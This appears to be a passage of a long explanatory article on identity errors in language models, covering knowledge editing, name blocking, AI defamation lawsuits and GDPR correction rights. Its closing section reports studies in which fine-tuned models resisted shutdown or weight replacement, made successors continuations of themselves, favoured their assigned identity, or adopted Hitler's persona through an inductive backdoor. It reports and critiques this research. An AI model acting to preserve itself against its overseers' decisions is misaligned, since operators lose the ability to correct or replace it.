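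Hiding knowledge can therefore create the problem a person complained about. In a similar example, Han and colleagues asked edited models what nickname Jackie Chan acquired as a construction worker in Australia. The right answer is "Jackie". A model edited with MEMIT to delete its knowledge of him answered "The Smiling Assassin". After consistency-aware editing, the model replied that it couldn't find the information.

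### Why a wrong identity might resist repair

None of these seven studies repaired both a false fact and a wrong identity for the same person. Youssef's and Jiang's teams undid edits to individual facts, and the other five studies deleted information about people whom the models already represented reasonably well. The claim that identity errors are harder to repair than false facts is therefore an inference, and the arguments for it vary in strength.

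One argument is that nobody has a complete list of the affected answers. Suppose a wrong identity produces 20 linked falsehoods and a developer removes each with a probability of 0.95. If the removals are independent, the chance that all 20 are gone is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, one falsehood would remain. To have a 95% chance of removing all 20, the developer would need a success rate of about 99.7% for each. The real odds could be worse, because this calculation assumes the developer has found every falsehood, and Ma and colleagues showed how much a self-generated list can miss.

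The odds of removing every falsehood could also be much better, because linked falsehoods are unlikely to be independent. If all 20 come from one internal fault and the developer has a 95% chance of fixing it, the chance of removing them all is also 95%. When a model has conflated the volcanologist with the accountant, the developer can also use the accountant's biography to predict which answers about the volcanologist are likely to be wrong. The developer has no such guide when a person's reputation has shifted, and many of the affected answers may contain no false statement.

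The errors may also come from many sources in the training data, which is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to clean the data and retrain. Waight and colleagues found that most copies of Chinese state-coordinated news were on websites other than the original publishers', so blocking those publishers would have missed them. But single facts can have the same problem, since hundreds of websites may copy the same wrong birthplace. Changing the weights directly doesn't require finding the sources, though they matter again when the developer trains the next model on the same pages.

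A stronger argument is that a person's representation is entangled with those of other people. Han and colleagues deleted five people from one model, one after another. The earlier deletions lasted, which they take as a sign that the method is robust, but their results also show damage to people they had not yet deleted. Deleting Bruce Lee lowered the model's score on Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57. Deleting Jackie Chan then lowered the score on the next person, listed only as Warren, from 0.76 to 0.26. Lee and Chan are both martial arts actors, which makes the first drop easy to understand, but the drop for Warren is harder to explain.

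Halevy and colleagues found that edits to single facts can also damage a model's answers about other people, so this is a difference of degree. Its size is unknown, because the experiments on single facts used different models and questions. Deletion may also disturb neighbours more than a repair would, because moving Castellow's representation towards that of a typical volcanologist might need a smaller change than erasing it.

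Deletion cannot repair a conflation, because the model has to represent two people where it now represents one. Removing "Marit Castellow" from Model B would stop it from attributing the accountant's conviction to the volcanologist, but it would also remove the volcanologist's book and medal and all information about the accountant. Correcting the six wrong answers one by one isn't much better, because an edit keyed to the shared name would probably change the answers about both women.

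To separate them, a developer would have to teach the model that two women have this name, which facts belong to each, and which details in a question distinguish them. Fine-tuning on varied documents about both women could plausibly do this. The questions that Li and colleagues generate might also help, because each one identifies the person by a fact before giving the name. For example, "Which volcanologist wrote a history of Etna?" applies to only one of the two Castellows. But their experiments tested forgetting, and none of the seven studies tried to separate two merged people.

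Retrieval can bring back either kind of error after a successful repair. Identity errors may be more likely to return, because a true report about a namesake is enough to cause one, while a wrong birthplace usually requires an inaccurate page. Unlearning might increase this risk by removing facts about the volcanologist that could have helped the model tell her from the accountant.

### When many errors have one cause

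The experiments with the unknown-entity direction and Barack Obama's neuron also provide good evidence that a small internal change can affect a great many answers. If a real loss of recognition had a similarly small cause, one adjustment might restore everything the model had learned about the person. That would be easier than correcting a false birthplace, where the developer has to write in a new answer without changing anything else stored under the same name.

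Slocum and colleagues implanted a false belief with a rank-one update, so broad changes from training can be compact too. A shift in Castellow's reputation could in principle be equally simple.

However, a compact cause has to be found. Youssef and colleagues could look among the largest terms of a matrix because a ROME edit is large and concentrated. An error from pretraining formed along with everything else in the weights, and there may be no earlier version of the model for comparison. A compact cause may also have other functions. For example, the unknown-entity direction helps a model decline questions about people it doesn't know.

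How hard an error is to repair probably depends more on its form and how it arose than on how many answers it affects. An identity error from a few ROME edits may be easy to undo, and a loss of recognition may have a simple cause. Conflation of two people from pretraining looks hardest to repair, because the model may never have learned to tell them apart.

Researchers could test this with invented people. They could train one model on a false birthplace for the volcanologist and another on documents that merge her with the accountant, then repair both models with the same method and number of training examples. The test would have to include questions that weren't used in the repair, and questions about both women.

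### Blocking a name

When a model can't be repaired quickly, a company can stop it from writing a person's name. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer and display an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon removed the block. Users found that several other names had the same effect, including those of the law professor Jonathan Turley and the Australian politician Brian Hood, who had both complained publicly about false statements ChatGPT had made about them.

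A block of this kind doesn't change the model's weights. Software outside the model checks the text for a forbidden name and interrupts the answer when it finds one. This is quick, and it reliably prevents sentences that put the name next to a false accusation. The model can still make the same accusation about "the volcanologist who wrote a history of Etna", since that description doesn't contain her name.

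Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. A filter that matches letters can't distinguish one David Mayer from another, so a teacher called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to draft a letter in his name, and an employer using it to summarise job applications might have received an error instead of a summary of his. An assistant could also be interrupted while summarising a web page that mentioned a blocked name only in passing. Blocking the two Castellows' name would treat both women as one person, as the original error did.

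A softer alternative is to instruct the model not to discuss the person. Choi and colleagues tested a standing instruction to say that it does not know the answer to any question about the person. In Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction raised the forgetting score from 45.5 to 64.8 without reducing what the model remembered about other things. In the smaller Phi-3.5 Mini, it barely improved forgetting, and the remembering score fell from 34.9 to 26.4. In Han and colleagues' comparison, the prompt-only method also did more harm to neighbours than any of the editing methods tested.

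An instruction can describe people, unlike a list of forbidden names. It could state that a volcanologist and an accountant are both called Marit Castellow, that only the accountant has a conviction, and that the assistant should ask which of them a user means. This would distinguish the two women without changing the model's weights, but only while the instruction is in the prompt, and only if somebody has already noticed the mix-up.

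## Defamation and the right to correction

Someone who finds a false answer about themselves can ask the company behind the model to correct it. If that fails, they can sue for defamation or, in Europe, complain to a data protection regulator. The difference between an attribute error and an identity error affects what a claimant has to prove and whether a court order will solve the problem, though courts and regulators don't use those terms.

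In the United States, a defamation claim has four main elements:

- *A false statement of fact about the plaintiff*, which must also damage their reputation.
- *Publication*, which means that somebody other than the plaintiff received the statement. One person is enough.
- *Fault*. A private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
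- *Harm*, such as lost work, humiliation or emotional distress. Some states presume harm when the accusation is serious, for example an accusation of a crime.

A defamation claim over Model A's error would fail at the first element, because saying that Marit Castellow was born in Scarborough doesn't harm her reputation. Model B's claim that she has a conviction for fraud is damaging, but the company could reply that another person named Marit Castellow does have one. Courts ask whom a reader would reasonably take the statement to be about. If the answer also mentions her history of Etna, it can only be about the volcanologist. If it gives only a name and a conviction, the case is less clear. This test differs slightly from Kripke's question because it depends on the reader's understanding rather than the history of the name.

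Defamation law doesn't cover the other identity errors well. Loss of recognition doesn't damage a person's standing, and a shift in overall reputation may not involve any false statement. US courts generally don't treat an opinion as defamatory unless it implies a provably false assertion of fact.

### An accusation its only reader did not believe

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. A journalist writing about a lawsuit had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint, the document that opens a case. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that ChatGPT wrongly described it as a complaint against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

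The first was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. He had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, and had seen several other warnings. He had also received a response saying ChatGPT could not provide what he wanted. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he admitted he had not believed the accusation.

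The second ground was the lack of fault. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure, which would require him to prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes made things up. The court wanted evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and Walters had none. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, reports that the court didn't find negligence either, because the company worked hard to reduce such errors and warn users about them.

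The third ground was that Walters could not recover any damages.

The reasoning about actual malice is the strongest part of the company's case. A developer knows that some of its model's answers will be false, but not which ones. If this general knowledge were enough, every false answer about a public figure would count as malicious, and a company that openly warned its users would supply evidence against itself. Under this reasoning, a public figure has little chance of winning a suit over a false answer that nobody has reported.

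The first ground protects companies less than it may seem to, because it depended on a reader who had many reasons to doubt the accusation. An employer who sees it while comparing fifty applicants may also doubt it, but could move on to the next applicant instead of checking.

### Two publishers and other companies' scams

In January 2026, Google's search page suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a Munich publisher, Verlagshaus24. Anyone who accepted the suggestion could see an *AI Overview*, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as a business with dubious practices. It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, changing its name to avoid identification, and billing people for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls that never took place. It also included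 advice for victims.

The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about other companies, which didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company, GeraMond, asked the regional court in Munich for an injunction, and the court granted most of it on 28 May 2026. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the supposed connection with the other companies as false. The publishers had provided a sworn statement that there was none, and Google had offered no evidence against this.

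In Germany, search engines have some protection from liability for the pages they list, because they can't check the whole internet. The court held that this protection did not cover the overview, which it considered Google's own statement. The system had worded and organised the answer itself, and had included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges added that people could use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries, and that only Google could influence how its system worked.

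Walters lost because he couldn't prove fault, but under German law the publishers didn't have to prove it to obtain an injunction. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in the case ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

Conflation doesn't explain every statement in the overview. Google submitted online reviews by the publisher's own customers, who complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. Some statements in the case, such as the claim that the publisher ignored written enquiries, might have come from such reviews. The court held that complaints by unknown reviewers did not establish that these statements were true. Google had to support the statements because they were so damaging, and it had not done so.

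The court classed the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects even when it is unreasonable. It banned the phrase anyway because the opinion rested on a false connection. It also gave less weight to free speech because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. But the court refused to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, because the overviews had not stated this and the court would not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. A person whose reputation has suffered through tone and emphasis would face the same difficulty.

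Google said in June that it would appeal, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that the ruling was not yet final. Digital Policy Alert's page tracking the case, *Germany*, listed the injunction as in force.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin took a different view of AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court decided that users understand them as digests of other people's websites, and it declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication. The case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than reputation, so the two rulings don't directly conflict, but they disagree about what an ordinary reader thinks an AI summary is.

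### The informant and the life sentence

In 1997 James Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. He agreed to work as an FBI informant, gathering evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and received a pardon in return. His memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*.

Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) describes the four AI Overviews over which Keene sued Google. Three allegedly appeared for the search "Jimmy Keene net worth" and one for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Three of the four stated that he had been sentenced to life without parole. One of these also stated that he had murdered three women, and another that he was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement.

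The details suggest that the system confused Keene, the informant, with his target, Hall, who is serving a life sentence in Butner. The two men have different names, so a shared name can't be the cause. A binding error may have attached Hall's sentence to Keene. This is an inference from the answers, and no court has established how they arose.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed Keene's claim to proceed on the three overviews about a life sentence, but not on the fourth, which described him as convicted of drug trafficking. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the decision does not establish that Google defamed Keene.

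Google argued that a disclaimer warns users that AI Overviews may include mistakes, and that readers could have checked the Wikipedia page. Durkin replied that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene's lawyer had seen none in test searches. Durkin also rejected the argument about checking, because a reader has no reason to open a source until something seems wrong. A citation makes an answer look like a summary of facts somebody has already verified. He distinguished the case from *Walters* because a person who types a name into Google is looking for information and hasn't deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work.

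Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false answers had continued long after he first reported them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the new allegations. The table combines them with some of the earlier ones.

| Date | Alleged answer about Keene |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | serving a life sentence for murdering three women |
| 27 June 2025 | serving a life sentence in Butner |
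| 15 June 2026 | serving a life sentence in Butner |
| 8 July 2026 | a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September 2026 | sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

If these allegations are true, the apparent mix-up with Hall recurred about a year after Keene's complaints. The last three answers contain a different kind of error. They are recognisably about Keene, who did receive a ten-year sentence for a drug offence, but they exaggerate his role and add claims about weapons. Keene says that he never sold guns and that nobody ever charged him with a weapons offence. Google could therefore have fixed the mix-up by July and still faced new complaints about false details.

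Keene complained to Google three times in 2025, and he says it apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. These exchanges are central to his case because, as a limited public figure, he must prove actual malice. He argues that Google knew about the problem for seventeen months and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in October.

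### Twenty-two accusations against one man

The alleged falsehoods about Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, don't seem to be facts about someone else. He sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers that its AI products allegedly gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Judge Adams (2026) lists them in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. They include accusations of sexual assault, abuse of a former wife who does not exist, and lying about military service. Four answers placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the last one described him shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the products also invented sources for their claims. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

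The accusations are more alike in tone than in detail, and no one else's life is known to match them. This pattern could arise if the model had learned a negative overall picture of Starbuck. It could also come from leading questions, because a model asked for the accusations against someone may invent some. To tell these explanations apart, testers would need to have the original prompts and ask the same questions about other activists.

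Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. Starbuck replied that two people had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI, and that his children and colleagues had received false statements too. He also cited a response that Google's AI had allegedly given him, which said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to rely on the same system he accused of constantly making things up.

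Starbuck's theory of actual malice included similar evidence. When prompted, Google's AI had allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google blamed manipulative prompts. The answer would prove Starbuck's claim only if the system could examine its own design, had found such a bias there, and had reported it accurately. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

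On 24 July 2026 she refused to dismiss the case. Delaware requires only that a plaintiff's success be "reasonably conceivable", a lower standard than federal courts use. She therefore did not decide whether millions of people had received the statements or whether anybody had engineered a bias. Google's records should be much better evidence on both points than a chatbot's account of itself, which is often unreliable.

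At trial, Starbuck would need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the statements, rather than the company generally, acted with actual malice. His best evidence may be his attempts to warn Google. He posted complaints on X in December 2023 and February 2024 about the output of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee corresponded with him, but later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he alleges that all 22 answers came later.

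The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing about the case in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), suggested that continuing to publish falsehoods after such warnings might be enough to show actual malice. He also discussed the case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which covers why Section 230, the law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect companies for text that their AI generates. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissal.

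### Disclaimers and the cost of accuracy

Companies can't guarantee that a language model will never produce a false statement about anybody. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could respond to the Munich ruling by removing AI Overviews in Germany, but that chatbot companies couldn't do the same because generated text is their whole service. Some might leave any country that adopted the same rule. Grünecker's lawyers worry that liability for every answer would encourage companies to remove too much. A model that refused to discuss anybody with a criminal accusation in the search results would be of little use to a journalist and would make innocent people with the same name harder to find.

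The Munich judges answered that Google had asserted, but not shown, that liability would make AI in search impossible. They also saw a tension in Google's defence, because the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for them if everyone knew they were unreliable and checked every link.

Disclaimers should still carry some weight. A reader who has seen a prominent warning beside an answer is less likely to treat it as established fact, and a company that gives such warnings is behaving better than one that doesn't. But a general warning appears beside true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help the reader decide which to doubt. In *Starbuck*, Adams would not assess Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of their wording and who had seen them. This is sensible, because a notice in the terms of service is likely to affect readers very differently from a sentence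 directly above an accusation.

A rule based on notice would avoid much of the conflict, because companies would have to act once somebody reported a specific problem rather than guarantee every answer in advance. Deciding what they would then have to check is difficult.

### What a company should check after a complaint

The Munich court considered whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when somebody reports it, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained. They sent a letter and an email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a very similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

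Google argued that it had to act only on obvious violations, and that the complaints had not made this one obvious because Google could not know whether the publishers had a connection with the other companies. The court answered that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it cited. An employee would need no knowledge of the publishers' business to see that none of the pages mentioned the supposed connection. The court also worried that people would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had not made the accusation and Google would escape responsibility whenever a falsehood took some effort to detect.

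This check takes little effort, and it would also have caught the alleged errors about Keene, since the cited Wikipedia page did not mention a life sentence. It works less well when two people share a name, because the newspaper report of the accountant's trial would seem to support a false claim about the volcanologist. The employee also has to check that the page is about the same woman. The check doesn't work at all if the model cites nothing or invents its sources.

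A useful complaint about an identity error would therefore say who the complainant is, whom the model seems to have confused them with, and how to tell the two apart. Castellow could mention her date of birth and the fact that she was living in Catania during the trial. The company should then ask its system several differently worded questions about her, with web search on and off, and ask about the accountant too. It should repeat the test when it changes the model. The company would also need some evidence for the complaint, because a person with a real conviction could claim to be somebody else to hide it.

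Starbuck's case raises the harder question of whether a complaint about one falsehood gives a company notice of the next. Adams had not seen the letters to Google's legal department, and she accepted only that they might have identified the same 22 claims. If the letters covered other accusations, Google could argue that it did not know about the new ones. If notice applied only to identical claims, a model could keep inventing new crimes for the same person. But if a single complaint covered every later falsehood about that person, the company would nearly have to guarantee accuracy.

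A reasonable middle position is that notice of one error covers others with the same apparent source. After Castellow's complaint, the company could predict that its model might also give her the accountant's degree, birthplace or address, and it should check for these. It has no similar list of likely errors for Starbuck, so a duty to investigate why the accusations keep appearing is more realistic than a duty to anticipate each one. A company that did nothing would struggle to claim ignorance.

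### An order against a list of sentences

The Munich injunction forbids eight statements about the first publisher and seven about the second, as they appeared in the overviews. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because its system no longer produced the disputed text. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the same statements again.

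A court order that lists forbidden statements works well against an attribute error. If a model falsely claims that the volcanologist won a prize by cheating, an order against that claim deals with the whole problem. Such an order works less well against conflation with another person, because a model can express the same confusion in many ways. If a court forbids a company to state that the volcanologist has a conviction for fraud, the assistant could still write that she gave up accountancy after a scandal in Leeds. German courts extend injunctions to later statements with essentially the same content, which helps with rewordings of the fraud claim, but the claim that she was an accountant is a separate one.

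One item in the Munich order forbids Google to claim that the publishers are connected with the other companies, which comes closer to addressing the mix-up behind the accusations. Most of the other accusations make sense only if that connection exists, so a system that complied fully would be unlikely to repeat them. The publishers could ask for this item because they knew which companies the overview had mixed them up with.

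After the complaints, Google's system also began to produce overviews stating that the publisher should not be confused with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This addresses the mix-up and probably helps readers more than silence would. But it keeps the innocent firm's name next to the word "dubious" and could lead readers to suspect a connection they would never have thought of. These statements came from changes to the system, and the court did not require them.

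American courts are more reluctant to forbid future speech. When they issue such orders, they usually limit them to statements that a court has already found defamatory. A successful plaintiff is more likely to receive money, which leaves the company to choose its own fix. It might choose the cheapest one and block the plaintiff's name.

### The European right to accurate data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another legal option. It governs the use of personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable living person, and it also applies in Norway. Companies cannot use it to protect their reputations, so the Munich court found that it did not apply to the two publishers.

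Three of its rules matter most here:

- *Accuracy* (Article 5). An organisation must keep personal data accurate, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
- *Rectification* (Article 16). A person can have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed.
- *Erasure* (Article 17). A person can have data deleted in certain circumstances, for example if the organisation processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

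An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. The person can also ask it to restrict use of the data while it checks their accuracy.

These rules cover errors that defamation law does not. The volcanologist could ask the company to correct "Scarborough" without showing that anyone had read it, that it had harmed her, or that the company was at fault. Disclaimers also carry less weight under them. A taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that warning users about unreliable output helps transparency but is not enough to meet the duty of accuracy.

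The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb tested these rights in a complaint to the Austrian regulator in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was technically impossible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block all other information about that person.

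In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, with the Norwegian regulator, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third, and was serving a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. These details make it difficult to argue in a legal case that the answer was about someone else with the same name. They would also make the accusation more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

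By the time noyb filed this complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer described Holmen as a murderer. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. As of March 2025, neither complaint had led to a decision. The Austrian regulator had passed the first to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it, and the Norwegian regulator had only just received the second.

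European regulators have also disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they do not, in which case people could demand corrections to a model's answers but not to the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case.

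The outcome of this dispute determines what Holmen can demand. If the law covers only a model's answers, adding web search might be a sufficient correction, as long as the false story doesn't reappear. If the law also covers the weights, OpenAI might have to show that the model no longer contains the story, which would be difficult because the story might remain in the weights without appearing in answers.

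Conflation makes it unclear what to rectify. In Castellow's case, every fact in the merged record may be true of one woman or the other, so erasing any of them could remove a true fact about somebody. The right to have incomplete data completed may be more useful here than erasure. The volcanologist could ask the company to add that two people have this name, with enough detail to tell them apart.

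## A model's representation of itself

When a user asks a chat assistant what it is, it might give the right model name but the wrong version, which is an attribute error. Or it might identify itself as another company's assistant, which is an identity error if its other answers change to match.

A model's *self-representation* is what it represents about itself, including what it takes "I" to refer to. "I" usually refers to whoever is speaking, whatever that person believes. When a man who thinks he is Napoleon says "I won at Austerlitz", he still refers to himself, so the sentence is false. "I am Claude" is likewise false when Google's Gemini produces it. But several things could count as the speaker when a language model produces "I". The speaker could be the model's weights, which are a file that can run on thousands of machines at once, or a single conversation, which is a separate run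 of those weights. It could also be the character in whose voice the replies are written, often called the Assistant, which is one of many characters the same weights can produce.

### Naming the wrong developer

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 commercial models for *Just Ask* in January 2026. Eleven named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, put indirect questions to 16 models. One asked the model to complete the label on a museum exhibit about itself, fifty years from now. Another asked which organisation a film detective would accuse of making the model. If a model avoided the question, an AI interviewer asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. Each model had 90 or 120 conversations, and another AI model judged the results.

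The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between versions of Qwen. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

One possible cause is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, some of which may include sentences such as "I am ChatGPT". But a model could learn the same sentences without distillation, because the web contains many copied chatbot conversations. Krishna and Jain acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Their percentages are also rough, because their questions invited storytelling and the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

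A model that names the wrong company as its developer could be making either kind of error. It may have learned only that "OpenAI" often follows "I was developed by", which would be a single false fact. The error would extend beyond that fact if the name affected the model's answers to other questions.

### What changes with the name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested self-preference by changing which model a system took itself to be. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. On the public website, it favoured its own name in at least 90% of its choices. Through the interface that programmers use, the preference disappeared.

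The researchers suspected that the model could not identify itself there because it lacked the website's hidden instructions, which began by naming it as ChatGPT. They added one sentence to the system prompt that gave the model either its real name or the rival's. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favoured "GPT".

| What GPT-4o was told | GPT or Gemini | GPT or Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
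| It was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| It was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less. When told it was ChatGPT, it still chose "Gemini" slightly more than half the time. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, so it doesn't depend on what a model has learned about a particular rival.

GPT-4o's other answers also changed with the name it was given. It favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its choices when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when told it was Gemini. The researchers also posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager and submitted candidates who praised one model and dismissed another. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12.

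These differences are small but mostly consistent. The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. A single false sentence about a model's identity can therefore make it slightly less fair to people it evaluates.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this was more than role-play, because telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias. But a model could be playing a ChatGPT that claims to be neutral and still favours itself. The bias would affect the job candidate whether or not it came from role-play.

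### Five meanings of "I"

A model could know its name, version and developer and still have no settled answer to what "I" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught models five different answers.

| Definition | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the exact file of trained numbers | when no copy of the file exists |
| Instance | this running process and its conversation | when the process stops, even if another process replays the conversation |
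| Family | the whole line of models, including successors | when the line has no members left |
| Goal | the outcome the model is working towards | when no system pursues that outcome |
| Preference | the model's stable dispositions | when nothing has those dispositions |

The same event can destroy a model's self under one of these definitions but not under another. Deleting every copy of a model's weights destroys a self defined by those weights, but a self defined by its goal survives if another system pursues the same goal.

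For each definition, the researchers prepared 1,200 short dialogues. They wrote 100 questions about what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, what changes it can survive and when it ends. Claude Opus 5 reworded each question 11 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. The dialogues were purely declarative, and a final check excluded anything that stated or implied a preference or intention, made a value judgment, or claimed consciousness. The researchers then fine-tuned five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on each set, which produced 25 variants.

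In the main test, an operator proposed to end one of the five things and keep the others, for example by replacing the model's weights and deleting every copy of the old ones, and let the model decide. Hao and Ho report that each variant became more likely to reject the change that would end what it had learned to call "I". The increase was 45 percentage points for the variant that identified with its weights and 8 for the one that identified with its goals.

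They describe these figures as increases over the original models, but the individual rates in their appendix don't match that description. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates, averaged over the five models.

| Definition | Reported increase | Compared with the original models | Compared with variants taught the other four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +18 | +47 |
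| Instance | +52 | +32 | +55 |
| Family | +27 | +43 | +24 |
| Goal | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Preference | +24 | −6 | +24 |

The reported figures are much closer to the last column. Training clearly affected which loss a model resisted, compared with models that had learned a different definition. For weights, instance and family, it also raised resistance above the original level in four of the five models. Resistance did not increase overall for goals and preferences. The original models already rejected changes to their preferences 97% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. The baseline is also uncertain because one original model, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to decide.

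Resistance to other changes fell in 14 of 20 cases by Hao and Ho's count, which matches the individual rates. For example, the original models rejected having their weights replaced 53% of the time, but models that identified with their family rejected it only 5% of the time. The training therefore didn't make models more protective of everything about themselves.

Model variants that identified with their weights, which can exist in several places, also made different choices about copies. When asked whether an identical system running elsewhere was the same individual as themselves, they agreed 70% of the time, while the original models almost never did. They approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases if the identical system would take over, but in only 18% if the replacement was unrelated. Variants that identified with one running process rejected both replacements at least about 90%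 of the time.

Another test asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The original models almost always chose a successor that would take instructions from the operator, and made it a continuation of themselves in only 4% of their answers. The family, goal and preference variants did so in 43–48% of theirs. This result shows a preference rather than disobedience. Hao and Ho describe it as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario left the configuration to the model and contained no instruction to make the successor obedient.

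The models made all of these choices in imagined situations. No model had access to its own weights or any tools, and the researchers trained each variant only once. Even so, dialogues that stated no preferences changed what the models chose. One explanation is that the models had learned from human writing that people usually protect themselves, and the definition determined what they protected. The word preferences that Lehr and colleagues found could have a similar explanation, in which a general association between "me" and "good" attaches to whichever name the model received.

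Hao and Ho contrast their study with *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), in which Chua, Betley and colleagues trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models developed related preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Chua's team changed what a model said about itself, which is the object in the triple notation for facts, while Hao and Ho changed what "I" referred to, which is the subject. Both changes affected many other answers. The line between attribute and identity errors is therefore even less sharp for a model's self than for Marit Castellow, whose birthplace affects little else.

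### Harmless facts that add up to a person

A model can also adopt an identity that nobody has stated. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For instance, the answer to a question about its favourite composer was Wagner. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the training in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

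Each answer is harmless and fits many people, but few people fit them all. If each answer applied to one person in ten, independently of the others, ten answers together would apply to one person in ten billion.

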